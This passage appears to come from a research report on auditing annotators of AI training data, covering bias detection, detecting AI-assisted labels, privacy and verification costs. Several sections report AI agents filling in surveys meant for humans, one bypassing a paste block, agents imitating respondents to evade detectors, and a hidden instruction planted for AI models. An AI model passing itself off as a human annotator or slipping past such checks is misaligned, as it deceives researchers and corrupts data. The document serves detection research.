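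### Studies that tried to find bad annotators

*False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators* is the closest match to the position test. Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2016) give each item a score and each annotator a position bias, which is zero for most people. To limit false alarms, their software adds a fake copy of each annotator's bias term to the model. A fake can look important only by chance, so they estimate how many flagged annotators are false alarms from the number of fakes that look more important than the real terms. The team aimed to keep false alarms to 10% of all flags.

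In simulations where 50 of 150 annotators were biased, the method found between 48 and 50 of them on average, and false alarms stayed close to the target. Detection was surprisingly good for the mildest bias. If position decided 10% of a person's 120 choices, they would choose the favoured side about 66 times instead of 60, a difference that often occurs by chance, so the simulated bias may have been stronger than described.

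On real data, the method flagged 17 of 94 people who judged which of two faces was older, six of 346 who compared the difficulty of texts, and 36 of 340 who compared universities. Nobody knows how many of these people were careless, so the study gives no detection rate outside the simulations. One of the 36 made only one comparison. Another chose the right-hand side in 324 of 577 comparisons, which would be unremarkable if honest people's true rates of choosing that side varied by five percentage points.

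Two people in the text study each clicked on the left six times out of six. The method flagged the one who matched the overall ranking on three pairs and cleared the one who matched it on five, though such a small difference could easily be luck. In a fourth dataset, on image quality, all 20 people flagged for one image favored the left. Xu and colleagues found that the software selected the left button by default, so lazy annotators could just accept it.

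The only recent detection rates for preference data appear to come from *Chatbot Arena* (2024), which describes a website where visitors ask a question, see answers from two models and vote for one. The test has four steps:

1. Code each vote as a number, for instance 1 if the second model wins and 0 if the first does.
2. For each new vote, calculate p, the share of earlier votes on the same two models that were at least as high.
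3. Add up −2 ln p over all the visitor's votes.
4. Compare the total with a threshold at five random moments during the first 100 votes, so that visitors can't plan around the checks.

The researchers hand-picked 25 visitors whose prompts were meaningless or highly repetitive, such as "hi" a hundred times, and 25 who seemed normal. The test flagged 13 of the abnormal visitors and one of the normal ones. Most of the 12 abnormal visitors it missed behaved oddly only some of the time. The paper gives a true positive rate of 90%, but this seems to be the share of flags that were correct, 13 of 14.

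Half of the visitors in this evaluation were abnormal by design. If 40 of 1,000 annotators were abnormal and the test's detection and false-positive rates stayed the same, it would flag about 21 of the 40 abnormal annotators and about 38 of the 960 honest ones.

Without ties, the test could also never flag anyone who judged only evenly matched models, whatever they chose. A vote coded 0 always has a p of 1 and adds nothing to the total. On evenly matched models, a vote coded 1 has a p of about one half and adds about 1.4, while the threshold rises by about 2 with each vote. The test mainly detects people who often vote for a model that others reject. *SciArena* (2025), which describes a similar website for questions about scientific papers, adopted the same test.

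Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, estimate everyone's reliability while they rank the items. They extend the Bradley-Terry model by giving each annotator a reliability β between −1 and 1:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(A) − r(B))))

If answer A leads by two points, a person with a β of 1 picks it 88% of the time, one with a β of 0.5 picks it 73% of the time, and a random clicker, whose β is 0, picks it half the time. A saboteur with a β of −1 picks it 12% of the time. The model can still use the saboteur's labels by reversing them.

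The team added four kinds of simulated spammers to about 250,000 comparisons of the ages of faces: random clickers, people who favour one side, saboteurs, and a mixture. Even when spammers made up 44% of workers, rankings stayed much more accurate with methods that estimate workers' reliability than with methods that ignore it. Without added spammers, the new method was only slightly better than the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, ordering 79.2% of pairs correctly compared with 79.0%. The dataset's organisers had already removed workers who failed gold questions.

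Shejole and colleagues report how accurate the rankings were, but not how many spammers the method identified. Each face appeared in about 55 comparisons on average, which helps to establish its score. Many preference datasets use each answer in only one or a few comparisons, so an auditor would need a reward model to supply the scores, and any bias in that model would affect the reliability estimates. A low β would not prove misconduct, because an annotator with unusual tastes could also have one.

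Real spammers are harder to find than simulated ones. Fleisig and colleagues tested three filters on ratings from known spammers. They also replaced those spammers with simulated ones who either clicked at random or always gave the most common answer. All three filters did well on the random clickers. Only one reliably found the simulated spammers with a fixed answer, and only in one of the two datasets. The real spammers that could be detected resembled this second kind. The team recommends also using time spent and test questions as evidence.

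The team considered 22 datasets and found only two with both individual answers and known spammers available. Yeh and Li's comparison of cleaning methods does not make up for this shortage, because those methods look for bad labels rather than bad annotators. Developers and vendors could make better tests possible by keeping the work they reject and recording why.

### Where annotation has an advantage over trials

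An auditor of annotators can remove a major source of false alarms by assigning tasks at random. Hospitals can't choose their patients at random, and in the ESPS2 stroke trial one site had the highest data inconsistency score because its patients were older and sicker. With random assignment, an annotator would get much harder or longer tasks than the others only by chance, so the remaining differences should come from the annotators or their working conditions.

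Tasks that need a doctor or a Portuguese speaker can go to randomly chosen members of that group. The auditor also has to watch for skipped tasks. HelpSteer2-Preference sensibly let annotators skip tasks they could not rate well, but someone who skips every long task will end up with an easier set. The log should therefore record the tasks each person received as well as those they finished.

Random assignment also lets the auditor run small experiments. The software can swap the order of two answers, send the same pair to a second person, or mix short and long tasks, and measure how an annotator's behaviour changes. A trial sponsor can't give the same patient to two hospitals to see whether their readings match.

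Annotators can also produce far more records than small trial sites, since one person might judge hundreds of pairs in a few weeks.

### Short records and uncertain identities

Each choice between two answers carries little information, so the tests need many of them. Niangoran, Barbieri and colleagues (2024), in *A New Centralized Statistical Monitoring Method for Detecting Atypical Distribution*, simulated trials in which one site had an unusual rate of a yes-or-no event. Applied to position, the results suggest how many pairs an auditor would need for a 90% chance of noticing an annotator if the rest of the panel picks the first answer half the time:

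| The annotator picks the first answer | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 20 |
| 80% of the time | 40 |
| 70% of the time | 150 |

With fewer than 150 records, the method also wrongly flagged 10% to 25% of normal sites. Among 1,000 honest annotators, that would mean 100 to 250 false alarms. Annotators who leave after 50 tasks may therefore never make enough choices for a fair test. Times and strength ratings carry more information per task than a bare choice, so an auditor should rely more on them for annotators who have done few tasks.

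Shared accounts weaken these tests too. If a careful annotator and a random clicker split an account equally, the account will match careful colleagues about 61% of the time and look like one mediocre worker. An annotator whom the vendor removes may return under a new name with no history. *Chatbot Arena* treats each IP address as a visitor, but two people in one office can share an address and one person can use several. The auditor could repeat the tests by device, vendor team and time of day, though each extra grouping raises the chance of a false alarm.

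Like comparisons between trial sites, comparisons between annotators fail if too many of them share a fault. If many annotators leave a default button selected or use the same chatbot, the resulting fault could look normal.

### When stress changes honest judgments

An annotator's choices may change because stress has affected their sincere judgments, not because of fraud or carelessness. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk call this possible effect a rater state shift. It could begin during preference work, when prompts involve abuse or self-harm, or carry over from content moderation for the same vendor.

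Their model uses illustrative figures, not measurements, to show how a modest shift could matter. Suppose that 20% of labels come from people under strain, and that strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the more comforting answer. That answer's recorded share will rise by three points. If colleagues under the same conditions also tend to judge alike, the data contain less independent information. With groups of 200 people and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, 1,000 annotators provide only as much information as about 48 independent ones.

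The hypothesis leads to five predictions:

1. The longer annotators have worked with distressing content, the more they prefer answers that validate a user's feelings without conditions.
2. Models trained on such preferences show this style most strongly on prompts about trauma or loneliness, and least on neutral questions.
3. Models whose annotators worked under different conditions differ most on emotional prompts.
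4. On prompts from distressed users, affected models offer much more validation than advice or referrals.
5. On borderline safety prompts, such as a mention of suicidal thoughts, affected models tend to offer support instead of a standard refusal.

All five are untested. Only the first concerns annotators directly, and testing it requires records that companies hold. The other four concern finished models, where a company's decision to make its chatbot warmer could have similar effects. The proposed pilot study would check whether software can measure this style reliably, but it would not test what causes the style.

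Comparing annotators with each other could miss the shift, because everyone on a distressing project might change together. An auditor could instead put tasks in random order and compare each person's early and late choices in a session. If someone picks the more comforting answer in 55% of 200 early pairs and 65% of 200 late ones, the difference is about two standard errors and could be chance. The same average change across 100 people would be about nine standard errors, even if individuals' underlying changes had a standard deviation of ten percentage points.

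Tiredness or a mid-session change in the instructions could also cause drift, so the auditor would need to check whether the drift varies with the amount of distressing material. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say that stable choices over time, after allowing for topic, model version and changes in the instructions, would count against their hypothesis.

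## Can an auditor tell when an annotator used AI?

An auditor can often tell when an annotator pasted a demonstration straight from a chatbot, but usually can't tell when a chatbot chose a preference label. With a demonstration, the auditor can examine the style of a few hundred words, and often a log of how the annotator entered them. A preference label is a single click, which looks the same whether the annotator or a chatbot made the choice.

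### Detectors for AI text

The best commercial detectors now rarely flag human writing as AI-written. Epoch AI, a research group, tested the June 2026 versions of three detectors on 495 passages of about 500 words, all written before ChatGPT. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them. Originality.ai flagged 4% overall and 10% of the fiction.

The detectors also caught at least 99% of the passages that models wrote from a short prompt. But when a model imitated an author's style after being given five of their passages, Pangram missed 10%, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%, and each missed about a quarter or more of the imitated scientific writing. An annotator could do the same by giving a chatbot a few of their own earlier answers.

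AI-edited text is harder to detect than text that a model wrote from scratch. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) reports that the detector Pangram wrongly flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts, but passed 26.5% of AI-rewritten abstracts in the social sciences and 45.2% in the health sciences as fully human. The miss rate depended strongly on which version of a model did the rewriting. If 100 of 1,000 demonstrations were AI-rewritten and the detector missed 35% of them, it would flag 65 and pass 35. It would probably flag none of the other 900, so a flag would be strong evidence of AI use.

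General-purpose models can now detect AI-written text too. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, found that Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully AI-written texts, the same share as Pangram, and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts. They also asked models whether the ideas in a text came from a person or an AI, which matters if an annotator puts a chatbot's answer into their own words. On stories that people had written from a model's ideas, Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the AI ideas in 98% of cases, Claude Opus 5.5 in 64% and Gemini 4 Argon in 30%. These rates may not carry over to demonstrations, because a story has more room for a model's recurring plot choices than a factual answer does.

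The rule barring reviewers on OpenAI projects from using detectors now seems too cautious for long English texts written entirely by a model. But Desai and colleagues' texts averaged 751 words, and many annotators write only a sentence or two to explain a rating. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025) found that even Pangram made slightly more errors on short passages. "Mixed" verdicts also need care. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on essays from before ChatGPT. Counting "mixed" verdicts as AI use made Pangram's false positive rate much higher. GPTZero's rose only modestly, but it rose about tenfold when less confident verdicts counted too.

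### What the annotation tool can record

When an auditor can't tell from a text's style whether an annotator used AI, a log of how the text was entered can help. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, gave 250 people a survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. The survey page recorded keystrokes, mouse clicks, timing, switches to other tabs, and everything participants copied or pasted.

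| Platform | Version of the survey | People | Suspected AI users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific | Five minutes | 50 | 8% |
| Prolific | Ten minutes | 50 | 2% |
| Prolific | Five minutes, with a request not to use AI | 50 | 0% |
| Mechanical Turk | Five minutes | 49 | 83.7% |
| Mechanical Turk | Five minutes, with pasting blocked | 51 | At least 27.5%, by a different measure |

The differences between the three Prolific groups could be chance, but the gap between the platforms could not.

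Xu and Malkin suspected participants of using AI if they copied survey text and also pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, or if they pasted at least once per open question. They also included anyone who admitted to using AI. A single copy or paste was weak evidence, since 30.7% of participants did one or the other. Pasted text sometimes revealed its source, as when one participant's included "Ask ChatGPT", a button label from the chatbot's website. The participant deleted those words before submitting.

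Other signals were weaker. A rule based on frequent tab switches matched the main rules for 79.9% of participants, but flagging nobody would have matched them for 76.9%. Suspected AI users took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for the others, though this difference could be chance. An auditor who looks only for very fast work could miss them.

The study has no ground truth about who used AI, and Xu and Malkin developed their rules from the same responses they then classified, so their percentages measure suspicious behaviour rather than confirmed AI use. The rules could flag someone who pastes their own writing from a word processor, and would miss someone who photographs the screen and retypes a chatbot's answer. Suspects passed a reading comprehension question less often than the others (67% against 91%), but this may reflect the platform more than AI use, because 41 of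 the 46 suspects in the groups that could paste came from Mechanical Turk.

Blocking paste did not produce good data. In that group, 29.4% gave poor answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies. Also, 13.7% of responses had no keystroke data, perhaps because those participants had disabled the code that blocked pasting. Xu and Malkin recommend allowing paste and recording it. This also suits an audit, because blocking paste removes the most useful signal.

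Browser agents, AI programs that operate a web page for the user, leave different traces. In 270 trials in February 2026, Xu and Malkin told three of these agents to fill in the survey. Gemini's agent always refused. When the survey asked for human answers, Claude's agent refused all 30 times and Perplexity's completed the survey seven times out of 30. Perplexity's agent pasted its answers, which the log would record. Claude's entered text without triggering any paste or keyboard events, so the paste block didn't stop it. An auditor should therefore treat a finished answer with no keystrokes as suspicious.

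### Agents that imitate one person

A determined annotator could have an agent imitate a particular person throughout a job. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) introduces ASURRE, a benchmark for testing whether detectors can catch this. Its human answers come from three surveys that predate chatbots, so people certainly wrote them. It also has AI answers produced in three ways. In the hardest case, an agent received a description of a real respondent's style, mood and habits, and completed the whole survey in character.

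The scores below are AUROCs. An AUROC is the chance that a detector rates a random AI response as more suspicious than a random human one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| How the AI was used | Best existing detector, by survey and setting |
|---|---|
| It answered from the question alone | 0.81 to 0.93 |
| It rewrote a person's own answer | 0.64 to 0.74 |
| It imitated a respondent throughout | 0.55 to 0.68 |

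These detectors were research tools and a prompted open model. The commercial products might do better, but ASURRE did not include them.

Wang and colleagues then looked at each respondent's answers as a set. The agents answered more optional questions than people did, wrote answers of more similar length, rarely gave very short answers, and stayed slightly closer to the question. The new method compares a respondent on these four cues with a few people known to have worked without AI. For each cue, it divides the respondent's distance from the group's median by the group's median deviation. The respondent's score is the largest of the four results. Suppose five known people answered 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4 optional questions. The median is 2 and the median deviation is 1, so an agent that answers ten scores 8 on this cue.

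This raised the average AUROC against imitating agents from 0.61 to 0.75. At a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of people, the method caught 27.7% of the agents, compared with 12.0% for the best existing detectors. If 100 of 1,000 annotators used such agents, it would flag about 28 of them along with 45 honest people. On one survey, it did little better than chance when the agents were instructed both to skip questions and to keep answers short.

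The method could be adapted to the reasons an annotator writes across many tasks. But annotation projects often require annotators to fill in every field and write to a set length, which would weaken two or three of the cues.

### A click has no style

None of these text methods works on a preference label, but the labelling tool can still log what the annotator does while choosing a label. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) describes a labelling project that flagged participants who copied the text of an item, since they might be pasting it into a chatbot. This check would miss anyone who used a screenshot or a phone.

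Agreement with colleagues doesn't help much either, because models now agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, repeated yes-or-no labelling tasks from 14 political science studies, such as deciding whether a text was negative campaigning. The three, all PhD students, labelled 100 texts per study, as did 13 models. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. On the seven tasks where people agreed most, alpha was 0.61 among the three people. When models were compared with them, it was between 0.47 and 0.64 for all but the oldest model. On the other seven tasks, alpha was 0.28 among the people and 0.29 to 0.44 when the same models were compared with them.

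The models also had trouble with the same texts that people did. On the first group of tasks, the models matched one person's label about 89% of the time when the other two people agreed with each other, but only 66% of the time when those two disagreed. An auditor therefore can't rely on odd mistakes on easy items to identify AI-chosen labels.

Nakamura and colleagues also recruited 165 crowd workers, who agreed with the three coders less than the models did. So an annotator who secretly submitted a model's labels could look more careful than honest colleagues. The study tested labels for political texts, not preferences, and its human benchmark was only three people who had not practiced the tasks. But the political texts had a written codebook to settle disputes and preferences have none, so it would probably be even harder to tell from a mismatch that a preference came from an AI.

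### When many annotators ask the same model

Outlier tests flag people who differ from the rest, and shared AI use can turn honest annotators into the outliers. Suppose that careful people agree with each other on 72.6% of pairs, as InstructGPT's contractors did. Suppose also that the chatbot agrees with them on 70%, and that two people who consult it separately get the same choice 95% of the time. Average agreement with a randomly chosen colleague would then be:

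| Annotators who use the chatbot | Honest annotator | AI user |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 72.5% | 71.3% |
| 10% | 72.3% | 72.5% |
| 30% | 71.8% | 77.5% |
| 60% | 71.0% | 85.0% |

Once about 9% of annotators use the chatbot, its users agree with their colleagues more than honest annotators do. That share is well below the 20% contamination at which comparisons between trial sites may fail, because AI users share whole answers and not just a tendency. Measuring agreement works hardly better when AI use is rare. At 5%, an auditor would need more than 5,000 pairs from one annotator to distinguish the one-point gap in agreement from chance.

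Real annotators converge when they see the same suggestions. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, groups of five annotators working without AI help unanimously chose 8% of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested. When the software highlighted those labels in advance, the figure rose to 38%. The majority applied one label to four of 200 quotes without help, and to 19 when annotators saw text suggestions.

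### Comparing labels with a known model

The auditor can give a model the same questions as the annotators and look for agreement between annotators that the model's answers don't account for. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) measures this with a score. Among questions to which the auditor's model gave the same answer, the score is how much more often two annotators' answers match on the same question than on two different questions.

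Suppose that, on pairs where the auditor's model picks answer A, careful annotators choose B 30% of the time and any two of them both choose B 15% of the time. Two careful annotators then agree on 70% of these pairs. Their choices on different pairs match 58% of the time, so the score is 12 points. Now suppose an AI user submits the answers of a chatbot that picks B on 5% of these pairs, independently of what people think. This user matches a careful annotator 68% of the time, whether their choices are compared on the same pair or on different ones, so the score is zero. The two kinds of annotator have similar raw agreement, but their scores differ because careful people disagree with the model for shared reasons.

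Zhang and colleagues tested this on a preference dataset with 10,461 comparisons, replacing some annotators with simulated ones who copied GPT-4, answered at random, or usually gave the most common answer. The new score averaged an AUROC of 0.85, against 0.65 for raw agreement and 0.68 for the Dawid-Skene model. In the worst tenth of the simulations, the two older methods fell to about 0.4 or below, meaning they tended to rate honest annotators as more suspicious than cheats.

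The method works best if the auditor uses the same model as the annotators. If the auditor doesn't know which one that is, Zhang and colleagues suggest calculating the score with several models and keeping the lowest. When few annotators cheat, or each uses a different model, Dawid-Skene often performs as well. The simulated AI users copied the model on every question, which real ones may not do. The most capable model in the test was GPT-4, and if current models' answers depend on more of the factors that affect people's answers, less human agreement will be left for the score to detect.

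### A supervised reference panel

A reference panel would show what annotators choose when they can't use AI. The developer could invite randomly chosen annotators to do some of their normal tasks in an office or on a locked-down computer, with phones out of reach. Nobody appears to have tested this on preference work, but judging by the arithmetic, a small panel could be useful.

Suppose that the panel matches a popular chatbot on 70% of pairs, while annotators at home match it on 77.5%. If people who copy the chatbot match it 95% of the time, the estimated share of home labels that came from it is:

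(77.5 − 70) / (95 − 70) = 30%

With 2,000 labels from each group, the 95% interval runs from about 19% to 41%, and it is wider if each person supplies many of the labels. This method estimates how common AI use is without singling anyone out. It depends on knowing which chatbot people use and on both groups judging similar pairs.

The auditor can also compare one person's work at home and under supervision. Someone who copies every choice from the chatbot at home would match it on about 95 of 100 pairs there and 70 of 100 under supervision, a gap of almost five standard errors. Someone who clicks at random at home would match it less often there, on about 50 of 100 pairs. But if a person uses the chatbot for only a fifth of the pairs at home, the expected gap is five points, which is too small to distinguish from chance with 100 pairs in each place.

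A panel would help with demonstrations too, because it would supply text known to be written by people. An auditor could use that text to measure a detector's false positives on the project's own tasks and writers. The ASURRE method needs only five such people, but they have to answer the same questions as the annotators being checked. References from a different survey made it noticeably less accurate. When one of the five secretly used AI, the average AUROC fell only from 0.75 to 0.73. With two, it fell to 0.69.

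### Recorded sessions and privacy

Software checks can fail even in combination. In *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025) describe a study that used bot tests, blocked pasting and included an invisible instruction for AI models to mention "hazelnut". About 1.6% of participants used the word. A few others passed every check but submitted identical nonsensical answers.

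Recording the screen would give the auditor more direct evidence. Xu and Malkin call it a last resort, because it invades privacy and people can still get around it. Rilla and colleagues consider audio and video recording effective but also warn about privacy. Many annotators work at home on their own computers, so a recording could capture private messages or other people in the room. A keystroke log is less intrusive but may preserve sentences the annotator deleted.

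Even a check that uses only the text can reveal an annotator's identity. Desai and colleagues found that, from the text alone, Claude Fable 5.2 could name the account behind 69% of comments by very active Reddit users. An auditor who sends demonstrations to such a model could learn who wrote them, even if the vendor had removed the names.

The developer could limit the intrusion by telling annotators in advance, recording a random sample of sessions, and deleting the files after review. It could also record only the annotation window, which would protect private messages but would not show an annotator using a chatbot on a phone. A camera placed to show the phone would also film the annotator's home.

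## What does verification cost, and when is it worth paying for?

Checking every item is expensive, and it is usually a poor use of money when errors are rare and random. A developer with a fixed budget would often gain more by buying extra labels. Checks are worth much more when errors bias many labels in the same direction, or when one bad demonstration could do serious harm.

### The price in trials

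Hamidi and colleagues cite estimates that source data verification (SDV) accounts for 25% to 40% of the cost of a clinical trial. These come from four sources published between 1999 and 2016, three of them before the FDA encouraged companies to check less. Other estimates suggest a lower share. *The Value of Source Data Verification in a Cancer Clinical Trial* (Tudur Smith, Stocken and colleagues, 2012) cites a figure of 25% to 30% of trial cost for all on-site monitoring in large heart disease trials, and a 2006 article put SDV at 46% of monitors' time on site. If both figures held for the same trial, SDV would account for only about 12% to 14% of its cost.

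The most detailed recent figures come from I-SPY COVID, a US trial of 11 treatments for severe COVID-19, reported in *Systematic data capture reduces the need for source data verification* (Abbasi, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The pandemic kept monitors out of hospitals while the trial was enrolling patients, so the sponsor relied on careful data collection instead. Staff at each site filled in a short daily checklist of important events for every patient, and a committee of intensive care doctors met for about two hours a week to review deaths and serious side effects. At 15 sites, software eventually copied laboratory results and medications directly from hospital records.

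After the trial had stopped testing all 11 treatments, a US government funder asked for traditional checks. This created a natural experiment on what SDV would add to data that nobody had verified this way. Between June and December 2022, monitors checked 10,101 of the trial's 44,486 forms (23%), from 333 of its 1,111 patients.

| Result of the checks | Amount |
|---|---|
| Data fields checked | 340,532 |
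| Fields changed | 1,234 (0.36%) |
| Patients whose recorded day of recovery changed | 9, by a median of two days |
| Side effects that nobody had recorded anywhere | 2 |
| Conclusions changed | None |
| Work by the sponsor and the sites | 61,073 person-hours |
| Total cost | $6.1 million |

Source data verification (SDV) cost $18 per field checked and about $4,900 per field changed. Abbasi and colleagues estimate that checking every patient could have cost more than $18 million. They acknowledge that sites were still cleaning their data at the time, so SDV may not have caused all 1,234 changes, and the cost per correction may have been even higher. The estimate of the sites' hours also relies on staff recall.

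Other trials have checked data for far less. Lane and colleagues report that the work took 51 minutes per patient in the prostate cancer trial where two data managers filled in new forms from hospital records. It cost £17,480 in all, or about £27 a form, compared with about $600 a form in I-SPY COVID. The I-SPY figure includes travel, meetings and answering monitors' questions. Such overheads could also make up much of the cost of auditing annotators.

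### A cancer trial with every patient checked

Tudur Smith and colleagues compared the results of a UK trial in advanced cancer before and after monitors had verified the important data for all 533 patients. The main outcome was survival. The monitors corrected 13 dates of death, two of which were wrong by a year, and found 29 deaths missing from the original data. These errors were spread evenly between the treatment groups, and the estimated effect on survival was the same with and without the corrections.

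One secondary result did change. The odds that a tumour would shrink were 2.45 times as high with the experimental treatment in the original data, but 1.67 times as high in the verified data. Most of the difference came from scans that appeared in only one of the two datasets. The verified data were not necessarily better, because the monitors missed 35 scans that the trial already had on file. They also failed to notice that four patients should not have been in the trial.

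Verifying survival alone through site visits would have cost an estimated £21,412. Looking up the same patients in the national death register cost about £2,023 and led to the same conclusion. Neither figure includes the sites' own time. Checking against an independent, centrally searchable record can therefore be much cheaper than a visit, though few annotation tasks have such a record.

### Why few corrections do not make checking useless

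I-SPY COVID had few errors left for monitors to find because its staff had worked hard to prevent them. Its correction rate was 0.36%. *Evaluation of Data Errors and Monitoring Activities in a Trial in Japan* (Kondo, Kamiyoshihara and colleagues, 2021) cites a median of 1.1% across 1,168 earlier trials. Hamidi and colleagues describe an observational study with few earlier quality checks, where the errors that SDV found would have changed the results. A developer that buys data from a new vendor may be closer to that case than to I-SPY COVID.

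The I-SPY result also has weaknesses as evidence about checking in general. Sites had a say in which patients the monitors checked, so a site with poor records could have steered monitors away from them. Abbasi and colleagues had helped run the trial, so they were evaluating their own system. The trial was designed to detect large benefits, which none of the treatments showed, so a few small corrections were unlikely to change its conclusions.

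A low correction rate is also weak evidence that nobody invented data, because SDV mainly finds copying errors. Tudur Smith and colleagues caution that sites in their trial received no payment per patient and had no obvious reason to cheat. Many annotators are paid per task, which gives them a reason to cheat, so the trial's low error rate is little evidence that theirs is low.

Monitors who check whether the records make sense may find more errors. In Kondo and colleagues' trial, monitoring visits led to corrections in 2.5% of the data, but copying errors and missing entries accounted for only 0.8%. The rest came from causes such as misunderstandings of the protocol or mistakes in the source records.

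### What annotation costs

Poor work raises the price of annotation even if the developer finds and removes it all. In Hartmann (2026), *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, people read Reddit comments and decided whether "they" meant a group, one particular person or nobody in particular. Labels from 41 crowdworkers who said they had expertise in English cost $40.98 per 100 examples. Hartmann kept the work of only 18 of them, which raised the price to $93.33 per 100 usable examples:

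$40.98 × 41/18 = $93.33 (allowing for rounding)

Hartmann first removed people who did worse than chance on a set of attention checks, then kept only the more accurate half of those who remained. That rule would discard many people even if everyone worked carefully, so removing 23 of the 41 doesn't mean that all 23 were careless. The rule also relied on known answers, which a developer doesn't have for most preference data.

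Hartmann's locally recruited students cost $68.75 per 100 examples, less than the crowdworkers cost after filtering. The students were right 80.8% of the time and the crowdworkers 68.5%, though this difference could be chance because there were so few students. But if Hartmann had kept all the crowdworkers' labels, each correct one would have cost about 60 cents, compared with 85 cents for the students. So the cheapest source depends on whether the buyer can tolerate errors or needs to remove them.

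Experts cost far more. *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (Malone, 2026) reports that platforms are recruiting professionals for $100 an hour or more. At the top end, recruiters are offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). The vendor Mercor puts the average for all AI trainers at about $31 an hour in *AI Trainer Salary*, but Fortune (2026) reports that Mercor's website claims an average of $86 for its own experts.

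Pay for similar work also varies widely between platforms. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* gives the median hourly rate that each platform advertised between 7 November and 4 December 2026:

| Field | Highest-paying platform | Lowest-paying platform |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 | $37 |
| Finance and accounting | $180 | $18 |
| Law | $141 | $20 |
| Software and IT | $110 | $30 |

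These are advertised rates from a job board, and some of the gaps arise because platforms hire in different countries.

The developer also pays the vendor's share. Sacra, an investment research site, estimates that contractors receive 60% to 70% of what Mercor's customers pay. If they receive two-thirds, an expert who earns $100 an hour costs the developer $150 an hour. There appears to be no published price for having a second expert review a demonstration, but at that rate a 30-minute review would cost $75. The same review by an attorney who earns $400 an hour would cost $300.

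### More labels or more checks?

A developer with a fixed budget can compare the two by asking how much information each would buy. At a flip rate of e, a preference label carries about (1 − 2e)² of the information in a clean one. Let c be the price of a label and k the cost of checks, averaged over all labels. If the checks lower the flip rate from e₀ to e₁, they are worth buying when:

k/c < ((1 − 2e₁) / (1 − 2e₀))² − 1

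The right-hand side is the most that a developer should pay for checks, as a share of the label price. If the checks halve the flip rate, it comes to:

| Flip rate without checks | Flip rate with checks | Most worth paying for checks |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 4% of the label price |
| 5% | 2.5% | 11% |
| 10% | 5% | 27% |
| 20% | 10% | 78% |
| 30% | 15% | 206% |

Suppose an annotator earns $20 an hour and takes four minutes to compare two answers. With the vendor's share, each label costs $2. A budget of $100,000 buys 50,000 labels, and at a flip rate of 10% they carry as much information as 32,000 clean labels.

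If a second person checked every label for another $2, the budget would buy only 25,000 labels. Even if that person corrected every error, the developer would have less information than it would without the checks. Perfect checks at this price would be worth buying only if the flip rate were above about 15%.

Spot checks could do better. If a reviewer checks 5% of the labels at $4 each, checking adds an average of 20 cents per label, and the budget covers about 45,500 labels and 2,300 checks. That is enough checks to use the two-round scheme for finding careless annotators on a team of about 240. If removing those annotators' work lowers the flip rate to 5%, the labels are worth about 36,800 clean ones, a gain of 15%. If the flip rate falls only to 8%, the developer roughly breaks even.

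This example assumes that the vendor replaces rejected labels for free. If the developer has to pay to replace half of the random clickers' labels, the gain shrinks to about 5%. The example also assumes that reviewers can recognise careless work, which is difficult when the two answers are close in quality.

The formula assumes that errors are random and evenly spread across topics, and that the developer has enough new prompts to make extra labels useful. It understates the value of checks on clearer pairs. Where 90% of careful people prefer the same answer, cutting the flip rate from 10% to 5% would justify spending about 55% of the label price on checks, rather than the formula's 27%.

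### An expert demonstration

The flip-rate formula does not cover demonstrations, so they need a different calculation. Suppose that an expert on $100 an hour takes two hours to write a demonstration, so it costs the developer $300. A second expert can review it in half an hour for $75. Suppose also that 10% of demonstrations are bad, and that the reviewer catches 80% of those and never rejects a good one. With $300,000, the developer can choose between:

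| | Good demonstrations | Bad demonstrations left in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Buy 1,000 without review | 900 | 100 |
| Buy 800 and review them all | 720 | 16 |

Reviewing everything leaves the developer with 180 fewer good demonstrations and 84 fewer bad ones. It is worth the money if a bad demonstration does more than about 2.1 times as much harm as a good one does good. If only 5% of demonstrations are bad, that ratio has to be above 4.5, and if 20% are bad, above about one. If the vendor replaces rejected work with good work for free, the required ratio in the main example falls to 1.4.

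Nobody has measured the ratio of the harm from a bad example to the benefit from a good one for ordinary mistakes, and it probably varies greatly between tasks. It was close to zero in Misra and colleagues' experiment with school maths, where later training removed most of the damage, so paying experts to check the solutions would have been wasteful. It may have been much higher when Wang and colleagues made 25% of their health advice subtly wrong. If the resulting harm outweighed any benefit from the good advice, each bad example did at least three times as much harm as each good one helped. Those examples were wrong on purpose, so ordinary mistakes may do less damage.

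This suggests reviewing every expert demonstration in subjects such as medicine, where a plausible mistake could hurt someone and no program can catch it. For code or maths, automatic tests are cheaper.

### When errors share a direction

Buying more labels does not fix errors that favour one kind of answer, because extra labels reduce sampling error but not bias. For a preference near an even split, the typical sampling error is 50 percentage points divided by the square root of the number of labels. A two-point bias is therefore as large as the sampling error at 625 labels on the same question. Nearly every comparison in a dataset gives some evidence of how answer length affects preference, so 50,000 labels could reduce the sampling error on that question to about 0.2 points. Even a one-point bias would then be more than four times the sampling error.

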